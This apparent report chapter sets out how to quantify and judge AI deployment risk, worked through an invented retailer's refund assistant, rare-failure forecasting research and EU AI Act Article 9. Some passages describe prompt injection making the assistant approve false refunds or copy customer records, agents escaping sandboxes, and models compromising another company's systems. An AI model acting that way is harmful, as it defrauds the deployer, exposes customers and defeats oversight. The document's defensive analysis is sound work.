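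The cap does not protect the 400,000 customer records. If the database answers any query from the assistant, a thief could perhaps copy all of them in an afternoon. The time until discovery then matters much less than it does for the refunds, because switching the assistant off after one day instead of three would not undo the copying. The records need their own entry, measured in people. The entry would record that a stranger could copy the addresses and orders of up to 400,000 customers, that this could not be reversed, and that it would put a few of them in serious danger.

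Only a limit on the records themselves would reduce that number. If the database released no more than 2,000 records a day to the assistant, the total after three days would be 6,000 people. A better limit would depend on who is asking. David C cites a principle from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can't open other customers' records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads that customer's message. Srivastava's invented refund agent has this kind of control, because its server restricts every query to the logged-in customer's account. A thief could then reach only the accounts they could already log in to.

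Without any such limit, the retailer would go against the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Answering refund questions may qualify, but open access to 400,000 home addresses is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive.

### Harm that nobody can price

If the retailer combined its two entries by putting a dollar value on each leaked record, it would leave out some of the harm. It should include legal costs and compensation in the financial entry, but those costs do not measure what a customer loses when a stranger learns her address.

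The UK government faces this problem on a larger scale because it has to compare floods with terrorist attacks in its risk register. It assesses impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, security, the environment and the economy, and scores it from 1 to 5. The score mainly reflects the most severe consequences, so a risk that would kill many people but cost little can still rank as catastrophic. The retailer could likewise rank its harms by their worst effects on people instead of by cost.

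An organisation already puts a price on everything implicitly, which is one argument for doing so explicitly. If the retailer refuses to spend $100,000 on protecting the records, it has in effect decided that the protection is worth less than that to it. Making the trade-off explicit may improve the decision, but the retailer would be setting the price of harm that falls mostly on other people.

A single total could also hide the more serious problem. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) favour numerical estimates where possible, but warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially ones that look precise. In the retailer's register, "$150,000" looks more exact than "400,000 people, some in danger", so a hurried manager could easily focus on the refunds rather than the danger to people.

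### Many deployments that share one model

The calculation so far covers only a failure of the retailer's own assistant, but other companies may use the same model. A message that takes over one company's assistant could work on the others within hours, and a faulty update from the provider could reach all of them at once.

Other kinds of software have already failed in this way. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The UK government drew on that outage when it added "digital resilience failure" to its 2026 National Risk Register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario as a mass outage like the CrowdStrike one.

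Suppose 200 retailers run refund assistants on the same model, each with a $50,000 daily cap and a three-day delay before anyone notices a problem. Each retailer's register would list a maximum refund loss of $150,000, but together they could lose $30 million. That is the most they could lose in three days, because the assistants would have different instructions and tools, and an attack that worked on one might fail on many others. The losses could also continue for longer than three days. Srivastava points out that a burst of failures with a common cause can exhaust an organisation's capacity to respond, and all 200 retailers might be calling the same provider's support line.

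It isn't obvious who could calculate the $30 million. The provider knows who its customers are but may not know what each of them lets the model do, and the retailers don't know who the other customers are. An insurer that covered many of the retailers might be best placed to ask each one what it permits, but insurers have neglected this kind of calculation before. McGuinness observed in 1969 that they made very little use of probable maximum loss for catastrophes that struck many insured properties at once, and used it very imprecisely when they did, although this was potentially its most important use.

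Sharing a model can also make controls fail together within a single company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. If both agents use the same model, a message that fools one may fool the other. Srivastava warns that controls fail together when they share code, data, vendors or credentials, and treats two controls as possibly linked unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise. A checking agent may be worth having because it could stop many ordinary errors, but it should not lower the calculated maximum loss.

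### Systems whose actions nobody can list

The refund assistant has a short list of tools, but nobody could write down everything an agent might do if it can browse the web or control an employee's laptop. Such agents are common. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 half of downloaded AI agents were built for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing or operating a computer.

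An organisation can still list what the agent can reach: the accounts it is logged in to, the money those accounts can spend, the files it can open and the networks it can connect to. The organisation then assumes the worst for each. An agent with access to the finance director's email and bank account has the same worst case as a thief with the director's passwords. Matias and Zhang similarly want regulators to judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, instead of by the computing power used to train its model.

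The result will often be too large to accept, and the practical response is to restrict what the agent can access until the list is short. The retailer could give the agent a separate machine, access to only a few approved websites, and a prepaid card that limits its spending to $200. The NCSC's advice of August 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, includes blocking network connections by default and using credentials that expire quickly.

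An isolated environment, or sandbox, can also fail. The NCSC warns that an agent might find a weakness in its sandbox and escape. Matias and Zhang describe a security evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI researchers lacked sufficient safeguards to keep their models from compromising another AI company's systems. A sandbox therefore needs the same evidence as any other control, and the register should state what the agent could reach if it escaped.

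If an organisation can't establish an upper limit, the entry should read "no upper limit established", and whoever approves the system should count that against it. The NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, says an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

### The objection that every worst case is unbounded

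Any harm can lead to a worse one, and an author could imagine a chain of events that starts with a false refund and ends with the collapse of the banking system. A critic could therefore argue that a worst-case figure reflects the author's imagination and is useless for making decisions.

Environmental regulators in the United States had a similar dispute. Federal agencies that lacked important information about a project's effects had to include a "worst case analysis" in their environmental reports. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985), which wrote this requirement, became concerned that it had led courts to demand more than the "rule of reason", which limits such reports to what is sensible. The council dropped the requirement in 1986. In 1989, the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the underlying statute did not require a worst-case analysis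 either.

The replacement rule from the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) still required agencies to evaluate unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, interprets the change as replacing worst-case analysis with a threshold, so that reports would cover only effects that credible evidence showed to be reasonably foreseeable.

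The same test works for an AI system. Most of the calculation relies on the $500 limit, the daily cap and the number of records, which anyone with access can look up. Mainly the knock-on effects require speculation, and the retailer can ask for evidence of each step leading to them. Touzet and colleagues recommend writing a scenario as a chain of events from the initial hazard to the final harm, marking where a safeguard might succeed or fail. A chain from a leaked address to a violent former partner is credible because such people do search for addresses, but nobody could support the steps from a false refund to a banking collapse.

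The critic is right about one part of the calculation, because the time until someone stops the system has no natural limit. Even with the cap, a theft that nobody noticed for a year would cost $18.25 million. The three days are only an assumption about how attentive the retailer's staff are. To make them a real limit, the retailer could program the payment system to suspend the assistant's refunds every third day unless someone in finance has confirmed that they are genuine. It could also pay refunds from a separate account that never holds more than $150,000 and only a person can refill.

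## Estimating how likely a severe outcome is

The maximum possible loss measures how much damage the refund assistant's powers allow, but not how often to expect it. A $3 million theft expected once in a thousand years is a different problem from one that is likely next spring. Likelihood is harder to establish than the maximum loss because it requires evidence about failures that mostly have not happened yet.

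### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average loss, found by weighting each possible loss by its probability. For harm that results from a failure, Srivastava splits it into three factors:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity

P(failure) is the probability that a single request produces the failure. P(harm given failure) is the probability that the failure gets past the controls and harms someone. Average severity is how large the harm is, on average, when it occurs.

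Suppose the retailer has rewritten the assistant's instructions since its last audit, and wrong approvals have fallen from 1% of requests to 0.5%. Meanwhile, more thieves have discovered that the order check can't see shop purchases. These now make up one in five false claims instead of one in ten, so the check misses 20% of wrong approvals. The average wrong refund is $80. The expected loss is then:

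0.5% × 20% × $80 = $0.08 a request

The assistant makes half as many mistakes as before, but the check misses twice as large a share of them. At 2,000 requests a day, the retailer therefore still pays about two wrong refunds a day, or $58,400 a year.

Each factor requires its own evidence. An audit of ordinary requests, or tests that resemble them, can provide an estimate of P(failure), but the estimate applies only to that mix of requests. The same audit would contain too few failures to show how well the controls work, so testers have to force failures and count how many get past the controls. Estimating severity requires records of actual losses, such as the amounts in the payment system. Srivastava limits the formula to harms with a meaningful average, such as money or hours of outage, which excludes a customer's fear after a stranger learns her address.

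Changing one factor can change another. In an invented comparison by Srivastava, adding a server-side limit to an agent cuts the chance that a failure causes harm from 80% to 1%, but raises the average severity from 60 to 70 units because the remaining harms are the larger ones. The expected loss falls from 1.92 to 0.028 units a session. A team that kept using the old severity figure would calculate 0.024.

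The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, such as the refusal of valid claims under the 30-day rule. For misuse, Srivastava multiplies the probability of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds and by the average severity. The probability of an attempt is the hardest of these to estimate, because it can rise as soon as thieves hear that a trick works.

### What an average hides

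Expected loss is useful for budgeting, but it can be small even when a ruinous year is possible. The following yearly losses for the refund assistant are invented:

| Kind of year | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes only | 97% | $50,000 |
| A theft that staff stop early | 2% | $500,000 |
| A theft over a long weekend, with no daily cap | 1% | $3 million |

The mean, or expected, loss is $88,500 a year. If the retailer set aside that amount annually, it would have more than it needed in 97 years out of 100 and far too little in the other three.

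The 95th percentile is the loss that 95% of years do not exceed, a measure that banks call "value at risk". Here it is $50,000, because 97% of years cost no more than that. It is lower than the mean, and it would still be $50,000 if the worst kind of year cost $3 billion. The 99th percentile is $500,000, so a manager could make the risk look smaller by choosing a lower percentile.

Expected shortfall is the average loss within a stated worst share of outcomes. The worst 5% of years here consists of the 1% that cost $3 million, the 2% that cost $500,000 and another 2% that cost $50,000:

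(1% × $3,000,000 + 2% × $500,000 + 2% × $50,000) ÷ 5% = $820,000

Srivastava's formula for expected shortfall averages all losses at or above the percentile, which works when losses vary smoothly. In this example, every year costs at least $50,000, so the formula would average all the years and return $88,500. With only a few scenarios, an organisation should average exactly the worst 5%, as above.

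The expected shortfall of $820,000 depends heavily on the 1% chance of the worst kind of year. If that chance were 2%, and the chance of an ordinary year 96%, the expected shortfall would be $1.41 million, while the 95th percentile would not change. A retailer that has run its assistant for a few months cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 2%. Srivastava reports a tail measure only where there is a defensible distribution of losses, and otherwise relies on stressed-loss scenarios. Most organisations that deploy AI probably have to rely on such scenarios too.

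### What clean tests prove

Tests can put an upper limit on the probability of failure even if none of them fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%.

A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests. Srivastava gives the exact counts: 29 clean tests for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. (The bound of 6% from 60 attempts, in the earlier example of a server check, is a little higher than the shortcut gives because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

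After 3,000 tests without a failure, the retailer still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which at 2,000 requests a day means two failures a day, or 730 a year. To bring that bound down to one failure a year, it would need about 2.2 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The bound also does not hold against an attacker, who chooses the inputs instead of sending typical ones. If one message in a million makes the assistant approve anything, three thousand random tests have only a 0.3% chance of including such a message, but a thief who found one could send it 2,000 times a day. To assess the risk from attackers, the retailer learns more by testing the limit on the payment server, which should hold whatever the message contains.

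### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

AI companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since people send popular models billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that scale from much smaller tests. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability". It is informative even when every test answer is harmless, because a query that gets a harmful answer once in 100 tries is more worrying than one that gets it once in a billion.

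One method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to predict record floods, suggests that the highest score among n queries rises roughly linearly with log n. The increase from the highest score in 100 queries to the highest in 1,000 can therefore be used to estimate the highest in 100,000.

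To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the errors must have been much larger.

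Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt, so the method has the same weakness against a determined thief as the bound from clean tests.

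Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure the chance of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for how much the alteration changed the odds. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

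Their results also show that a single test can greatly understate the risk. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers sampled one answer per request. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Wording also had a large effect. Another model, Phi-4, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the researchers used the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have.

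A retailer could use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) because it needs only prompts and responses. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts that produced the worst responses and generates similar ones. If every stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough. The researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. So far they have tried the method only on models that produce excessively long or repetitive answers.

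OpenAI's "deployment simulation", described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), starts from real use instead. Developers replay the openings of past conversations, let a new model write the next response and count the misbehaviour. They can publish the expected rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. Eshra and colleagues note that the method is less precise for very rare events, and that tools make it harder to use because a faithful replay may have to recreate the state of an outside system. The retailer could do something similar by running last month's refund requests through a new model with payments switched off. That should reveal a change in everyday mistakes, but probably not the one-in-a-million message that a thief could exploit.

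### Fault trees, event trees and controls that fail together

If nobody has seen a severe event from beginning to end, an organisation can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each one. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the retailer to pay a false refund, the assistant must approve it and the order check must miss it. Since both must happen, their probabilities multiply. The wrong approval could come from a mistake or from instructions hidden in a message. Either is enough, so the probability of a wrong approval is one minus the chance that neither happens. If mistakes affect 0.4% of requests and hidden instructions 0.1%, that probability is just under 0.5%.

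An event tree runs forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. Suppose a thief has just made the assistant approve a false refund. An alert detects 90% of such cases, staff act in time in 80% of those, and they stop the payment in 80% of the cases where they act in time. The response therefore prevents 58% of the losses and lets 42% through, so the alert's 90% detection rate alone greatly overstates the protection.

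Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. People often multiply figures from separate tests, which assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose the retailer adds a clerk to review refunds after the order check. The check still misses 20% of wrong refunds, and in a separate test with planted errors, the clerk misses 10%. If the two were independent, 2% of wrong refunds would get past both, and the expected loss would fall from $58,400 a year to $5,840.

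But the clerk looks up purchases in the same database as the order check. The clerk catches every false claim about a website purchase and misses only claims about shop purchases, which the order check also misses. Both controls therefore fail on 10% of wrong approvals, and the expected loss is $29,200, five times the estimate that assumed the controls fail independently.

If the clerk worked from till receipts instead, the clerk might miss only website purchases, which the order check blocks. The two controls would then never fail together, although each would have the same failure rate as before. When nobody knows how two controls are related, Srivastava uses limits that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out in 1951. The chance that both fail is at most the smaller of their two failure rates. It is at least the sum of the rates minus one, or zero if that is negative. For rates of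 10% and 20%, the chance that both fail is between 0% and 10%. The retailer could narrow this range by sending false approvals through both controls in sequence and counting how many get past both.

The inputs to a tree are also uncertain. Suppose the 0.5% comes from an audit that found 5 wrong approvals in 1,000 requests, and the 20% from a test in which the check missed 40 of 200. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.16% to 1.16% for the first rate and 15% to 26% for the second. If the average wrong refund is between $60 and $100, multiplying all the low values gives about $10,500 a year and multiplying all the high values gives about $220,000.

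The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values and repeating this thousands of times. With a lognormal distribution for each input, the middle 95% of results run from about $17,000 to $139,000. But a basic simulation draws each input separately, so it also assumes the inputs are independent. If a wave of thieves pushes up both wrong approvals and claims for shop purchases, both inputs will be high at the same time and the true range will be wider.

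### SaferAI's method

The retailer can at least audit its own requests. For a question such as how much damage criminals will do with AI next year, there is little to audit. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for such cases in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack, then removes combinations that are implausible or nearly identical. For cyber attacks, this reduced 560 possible combinations to nine.
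2. Build a model of each scenario from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review. To test the review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
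4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, usually scores on benchmark tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation. The team uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, so that one cause can affect several steps.

The fifth step uses a structured form of expert elicitation. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the true value is within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. This is meant to reduce overconfidence. The method would also work on a small scale. Before estimating the chance of a weekend theft, the retailer could ask its head of payments, a fraud investigator and someone at its bank the same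 questions.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. These experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

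In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The largest increase at the 2025 level was in amateur phishing. The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates and so lowered the averages for purely statistical reasons.

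For the scenario that both Claude and human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, its estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Claude also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, even though it had been told that the more capable one could do everything the other could. The experts made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

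Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities. Even using them for priorities requires care, because the statistical problem with Claude's ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease. The 2025 results are also out of date because they assume attackers use models that are now more than a year old.

The method is also weak at estimating severe outcomes, because experts estimate their uncertainty about the *average* damage, not how much the damage varies from one attack to the next. If a few catastrophic attacks cause most of the harm, the estimated total is probably too low, and the researchers suggest modelling those attacks separately. The simulation of the retailer's wrong refunds has the same weakness, because its range of $17,000 to $139,000 describes uncertainty about the yearly average. The retailer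 could lose much more in a single bad weekend.

### The charge of false precision

A common objection to these estimates is that they make opinions look like measurements. "$58,400" appears exact to the nearest hundred dollars, although the audit behind it found only five wrong approvals. The problem is worse for harms that nobody has yet seen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that discussions of AI safety often infer the severity of harms from limited evidence. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a number. A manager may copy "$820,000" into a presentation without mentioning that somebody made up the 1% used to calculate it.

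Defenders of numerical estimates reply that anyone who rates a risk as "low", as Anthropic does for some risks from its models, has also judged how likely and how bad it is, but readers can't tell what that judgment was. One reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of a "significant" increase in damage is very hard to prove wrong, while anyone can compare a forecast of a tenfold increase with the next year's losses. Numbers also help experts find exactly where they disagree.

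The reply is convincing for estimates that somebody will eventually check. The retailer can find out in about a month whether it pays two wrong refunds a day. But it couldn't check a 1% yearly chance of a major theft within anyone's career, so a wrong number could stay in the register as long as a vague word.

US aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not confirm this rate, because it would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore calculate it from the failure rates of parts, many of which they can measure. AI developers have few comparable rates, so their estimates are least reliable for rare disasters, where decision-makers most want them.

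A sensible compromise is to round the number and state its source. "Roughly $60,000 a year, based on five errors in an audit of 1,000 requests" is harder to mistake for a measurement than "$58,400", and it is still specific enough for a critic to dispute.

### When to record a range or refuse to estimate

The entry should be a range when there is some evidence for every factor. The retailer's range for wrong refunds is wide, but it still shows that a new control costing $200,000 a year would almost certainly not pay for itself by preventing ordinary wrong refunds. If the only evidence is a clean test, the entry should give an upper bound and the conditions it applies to, such as "below 0.1% for ordinary requests, unknown for attackers".

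Comparing two ranges can be misleading when they share an unknown. Srivastava gives an invented example in which an organisation estimates how much a monitoring system would save over 100,000 sessions. The unknown failure rate is the same with and without monitoring, and using the same value for it in both calculations gives a saving of 252 to 6,912 units. Calculating the two ranges of losses separately, then subtracting one from the other, gives a saving of −7,976 to 11,576 units, which suggests that monitoring might make things worse.

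Refusing to estimate is right when there is no evidence for an essential factor, such as how many people will try to get other customers' addresses from the assistant. A range of zero to 400,000 records would be true but would add nothing to the maximum already in the register. The retailer should write "no estimate", keep the testers' success rate beside it, and say what would make an estimate possible, such as a few months of logs of who asks for addresses.

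A team that suspects the answer is bad may also decline to give an estimate to avoid alarming its managers. Srivastava's rules discourage this by treating any claim without an adequate estimate as unresolved. They forbid full deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, which gives the team a reason to collect the missing evidence.

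## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

After estimating how often the refund assistant will fail and at what cost, somebody still has to decide whether the risk is low enough for the retailer to keep running it. European law will soon require that decision for some AI systems.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, essential services and policing. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, paragraph 5 requires measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable", but it does set out an order of measures:

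1. Design. The provider eliminates or reduces risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the way it designs and develops the system.
2. Controls. Where appropriate, it adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate.
3. Information and training. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, trains them.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and tests show that it marks down older people. The company should first try to remove the cause, perhaps by dropping graduation dates from the data. If some bias remains, the company could add a check that flags shortlists skewed toward younger applicants. It should also tell employers about any remaining bias, but the warning can't replace fixing the data.

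Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Providers therefore don't have to answer for things they cannot control, such as an employer who is determined to discriminate. Read literally, though, the limit would also, oddly, exclude a severe risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, and the provider would not have to count that risk when judging the overall risk. The gap may be small in practice, because information about a risk will often reduce it a little. A provider that relies on the exclusion should still record the risk, because people are exposed to it whether or not Article 9 covers it.

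The refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, because shop refunds are not among the uses the Act lists. The retailer can still use the procedure.

### A postponed duty and an unfinished standard

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards that providers will use to comply.

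The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 11 November. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European organisations in charge, have temporarily allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next edition.

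Approval of prEN 18228 is not guaranteed. A companion draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). That standard has since succeeded, and on 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal now lists it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Once a standard is listed, the law presumes that a provider following it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission reviews each standard before listing it, so prEN 18228 would have to pass that review too.

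The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels, and the finished version will not give them either. It defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so each company must work out what those values are. The people who write such standards therefore have some influence over what counts as acceptable, and outsiders cannot easily follow their work. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

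### How the wording changed

The EU institutions disagreed about how much a provider should have to do. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the three drafts that went into the final negotiations.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from EU rules on medical devices, which define it to exclude any reduction that would make a device less useful on balance. The proposal left out that definition, and the Commission had read the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to a standard that let device makers consider costs, and a later version of the standard ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put any cost-benefit analysis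 in a separate document.

The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to cover only the risks "most likely to occur" and those a provider could reasonably mitigate. The Parliament's draft referred to risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced "as far as technically feasible". It would also have involved outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, and weighed safety measures against the system's benefits.

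The final text combines the Council's limit on reasonable mitigation, in paragraph 3, with the Parliament's "technically feasible", in paragraph 5. But "reasonably" no longer appears before "judged", and Article 9 doesn't mention outside stakeholders or the weighing of benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had argued that "technically feasible" would be workable only if read together with the Parliament's other references to reasonableness, several of which the final text omits. Paragraph 4 still calls for "an appropriate balance" in applying the measures, so a court could allow providers to consider costs, but providers can't be sure of that until one does.

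### Five tests for "enough"

Apart from technical feasibility, organisations use at least four other tests to decide when they have done enough, and these can lead to very different decisions. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 valid claims a year, and each refusal costs the customer $80 on average, for a total of $80,000. A partial review, in which staff recheck any refused claim that matches an order on file, would cost the retailer $90,000 a year and leave 250 wrong refusals. A full review, in which a person decides every claim the assistant doesn't approve, would cost $500,000 a year and leave 50 wrong refusals.

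| Test | Applied to the wrong refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As far as technically feasible | The full review is feasible, whatever it costs | Full review |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The partial review costs $90,000 and saves customers $60,000, which is not grossly disproportionate. The full review costs $410,000 more and saves another $16,000, which is | Partial review |
| Cost against benefit | Both reviews cost more than they save | No review |
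| Fixed threshold of one wrong refusal in 1,000 requests | The limit is 730 a year. The assistant exceeds it now but would meet it with the partial review | Partial review |
| Comparison with existing risk | Before the assistant arrived, staff wrongly refused 1,500 claims a year | No review |

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace the usual explanation of it to a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. An organisation may leave out a safeguard only if the safeguard's burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and some regulators require a greater disproportion as the risk grows. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, which has many unlikely but grave risks. ALARP has no fixed ratio, though, so a retailer that dislikes the partial review could argue that paying $1.50 to save a customer $1 is already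 grossly disproportionate.

Whether the partial review is worth its cost depends on what the retailer counts. The review is worthwhile if the time and worry of a wrong refusal bring the harm to more than $120 a customer. The retailer keeps the money whenever it wrongly refuses a claim, so if it counted only its own accounts, its mistakes would look like income. A fair comparison has to include customers' losses and any loss of usefulness a safeguard causes. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of a 5 km/h speed limit, which nobody wants even though it would prevent many accidents.

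A fixed threshold is the easiest test to check, and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against thresholds they have set in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. If the retailer chose its threshold after counting the wrong refusals, it could set it at one in 500 and pass without changing anything. A threshold also gives the provider no reason to improve the system once it has passed, even if a cheap change would halve the errors.

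Comparing the remaining risk with the existing risk has a different weakness, because the existing risk may never have been acceptable. The new errors may also fall on different people. If staff made mistakes at random but the assistant's mistakes are mostly refusals of customers who write in broken English, those customers could be worse off even though there are fewer mistakes in total.

Technical feasibility is the strictest of the five, at least in theory. The history of medical devices suggests that companies under such a rule still calculate the costs but stop disclosing their calculations. Where the law allows a choice, the retailer would probably do best to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance, then reduce any risk below that limit to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

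### The argument for accepting a risk

Passing one of these tests is only part of the argument for accepting a risk. The whole argument has four premises:

1. The organisation has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can.
2. The harm that could still happen is limited.
3. The benefit of running the system justifies that harm.
4. The organisation treats the people at risk fairly.

If all four are true, the remaining risk is acceptable.

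Reducing a risk does not by itself show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that a system with every feasible safeguard may still be too dangerous for the benefit it brings. Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to a playground. Soft ground and rounded edges are sensible, but a parent would also want to know how often children fall and whether one climbing frame causes most of the serious injuries.

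To judge whether harm is limited, Van Lier and colleagues consider its likelihood and severity, how many people are at risk and how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and what resources the system can use. On this view, a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while a low probability does not make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable. For example, wrong refusals might be acceptable if customers can appeal easily, but leaked home addresses would not be. Any limit is partly a prediction, and conditions can change. Some playground equipment now burns children because summers have become hotter, which its designers may not have foreseen. Van Lier and colleagues therefore treat a risk as acceptable only while people can still revise the assessment.

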